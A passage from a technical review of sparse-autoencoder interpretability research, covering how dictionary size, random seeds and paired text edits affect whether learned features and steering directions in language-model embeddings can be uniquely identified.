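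They then varied the autoencoder's size and the number of true features. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two training runs matched each other at only 0.77 because the spare features could differ between runs. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, these averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60. The number of true features in a language model is unknown, so researchers can't choose the right size in advance.

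### Dictionaries of the wrong size

Peng and colleagues ask what an autoencoder learns when it is too small. They assume that every embedding is exactly a sum of at most K of M "atomic" features with nonnegative strengths, and that no combination of up to 2K dictionary vectors nearly cancels out. They also require every set of K features to occur together with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, a different dictionary that reproduces every embedding exactly can't use fewer than K features per input. If it has fewer than M vectors, it must use at least 2K features for some input.

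They illustrate the idea with a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would save space in a small vocabulary. But to describe a tree on its own, the speaker would need a second word that cancels the sidewalk. This vocabulary would be no smaller than one with separate words for tree and sidewalk, and describing a lone tree would take two words instead of one.

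The assumption about combinations is implausible for language. The theorem requires some sets of active features to include "tiger" without "animal", but a text about tigers is always about animals. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for such hierarchies, as part of what they call the recovery principle. A dictionary that is too small still approximately recovers the atomic features most common in its training data, if it is trained with the right sparsity and its loss is close to the best possible. A larger dictionary recovers these and some rarer ones.

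This gives predictions that researchers can check without knowing the atomic features. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, a far higher proportion than for principal components.

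They also looked at hierarchies of places, species and word beginnings. Earlier studies had found that a broad feature in a small autoencoder often splits into narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. The theory predicts that the broad feature will eventually return alongside the narrow ones. At every level of the three hierarchies, recovery was best in one of the two largest autoencoders, and recovery of some broad features worsened before it improved again.

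These results agree with the theory and count against the view that larger autoencoders only produce finer and finer features. They don't establish that the atomic features exist, since similar training methods could favour similar directions for other reasons. Both models produce vectors for whole texts, so the results may not hold for models that generate text.

### Do different random seeds find the same features?

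If sparsity determined the dictionary, autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same features whatever their initial weights. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which is its entry in the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this prediction in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing the features of two TopK autoencoders one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vector and matching by decoder vector both paired it with the same feature, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Song and colleagues instead averaged the cosine similarity between matched decoder vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders and called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with the feature's own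 was at least 0.7.

| Study | Network | Features per autoencoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42 per cent shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30 per cent shared by two runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52 per cent stable, 10 per cent in almost no other run |

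The figures conflict less than they seem to, because an average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with many features having no good match. In the data of Song and colleagues, about 17 per cent of matched pairs had a cosine of 0.58 or below. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one. Paulo and Belrose used larger autoencoders and a stricter criterion, and found that the overlap falls as the number of features grows. Even with nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a Pythia autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

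The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with a standard sparsity penalty than with TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where 81 per cent of features were stable with the standard penalty. That autoencoder explained only 83 per cent of the variance, however, so the more stable autoencoder does not necessarily describe the activations better. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, partly because their standard autoencoders had many rarely active features, which lowered the average.

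Common features recur more reliably than rare ones. Song and colleagues found that the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most common. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. They also found that removing unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many. Automatically generated explanations of unstable features tended to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

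More training reduces this instability but doesn't seem to remove it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the training loss. If these were the only cause, a better optimiser could in principle find a single dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues give evidence for another cause. Although the unstable features differed from run to run, the subspaces they spanned were similar. To show how this can happen, they built artificial data with 100 features, 20 of them in a single plane, in a 32-dimensional space. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The uniqueness theorem leads us to expect this, because any three vectors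 in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails if two or more features can be active at once. The data may then determine the plane but not a unique set of features within it. Real features with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, could cause the same problem.

The features that do recur aren't just a product of the method. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic explanations of those features could still score well, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a feature is real. Paulo and Belrose also found features with good explanations that appeared in only one run.

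Seed consistency is necessary but not sufficient to show that sparsity can remove the linear ambiguity. Each of the three studies compared autoencoders trained on the activations of a single fixed network. The same training method could still find different features in an equivalent network with stretched activations. A stricter test would train autoencoders on two separately trained language models and compare the dictionaries after fitting a linear map between the models. Checking whether the recurring features match human concepts is a separate test that requires labelled examples, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison with supervised probes.

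### Pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts

A text may involve hundreds of concepts at once, but a small edit changes only a few of them. Joshi and colleagues (2025) use this to identify steering directions from pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown concepts. Suppose that each concept has a fixed direction in the embedding space, and let B be the matrix with these directions as columns. If an edit changes the concepts by an amount Δz, the embedding changes by

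f(x̃) − f(x) = B Δz

where x̃ is the edited text and most entries of Δz are zero. Everything the two texts have in common cancels. The problem is then to find a sparse dictionary for the differences instead of the embeddings, and the columns of B are the steering directions.

For example, let the direction for language be (1, 0) and the direction for formality be (1, 1). Pairs that differ in only one of these concepts give differences along its direction, while pairs that differ in both give differences elsewhere in the plane. If enough pairs change a single concept, the two lines can be identified without labeling which concept each pair changed. In an equivalent model, the lines run along A(1, 0) and A(1, 1), the steering directions that have the same effects there. The lengths and signs of these directions remain arbitrary.

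Unlike ICA, this approach doesn't require concepts to be independent in the corpus. French texts can be more formal on average, as long as some edits change the language but not the formality. If every translation into French also made the text more formal by the same amount, the differences would lie on one line, and the two concepts would look like one. If the amount varied, the differences would span a plane, but they wouldn't show which directions in it represent the concepts.

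Pairs can also distinguish between descriptions that the posterior over concepts does not. In the example of "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", two descriptions fit the four words equally well. The first uses gender and royalty, and the second uses gender and an artificial concept that is true only of "king" and "woman". Changing "man" to "woman" changes one concept in the first description and two in the second, so a preference for sparse changes favours the first. But this information comes from whoever made the pairs. If the pairs always changed gender and royalty together, as from "man" to "queen" or from "king" to "woman", they would favour the second description.

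This assumption is the easiest in this section to test on a language model, because researchers can produce the pairs themselves. They can learn the directions from some pairs and check whether a few of those directions reconstruct the differences for new pairs. They can also add a direction to the embeddings of unrelated texts and test whether it changes the same log-ratios each time.

The test could fail for two reasons. First, an edit can make unintended changes. Translating a text, for example, also changes its length and tokens. Second, the same concept may move the embedding in different directions in different contexts, as the idiom "take it easy" suggests for comparatives. In that case there is no single steering direction to identify, and more pairs would reveal the problem but not fix it.
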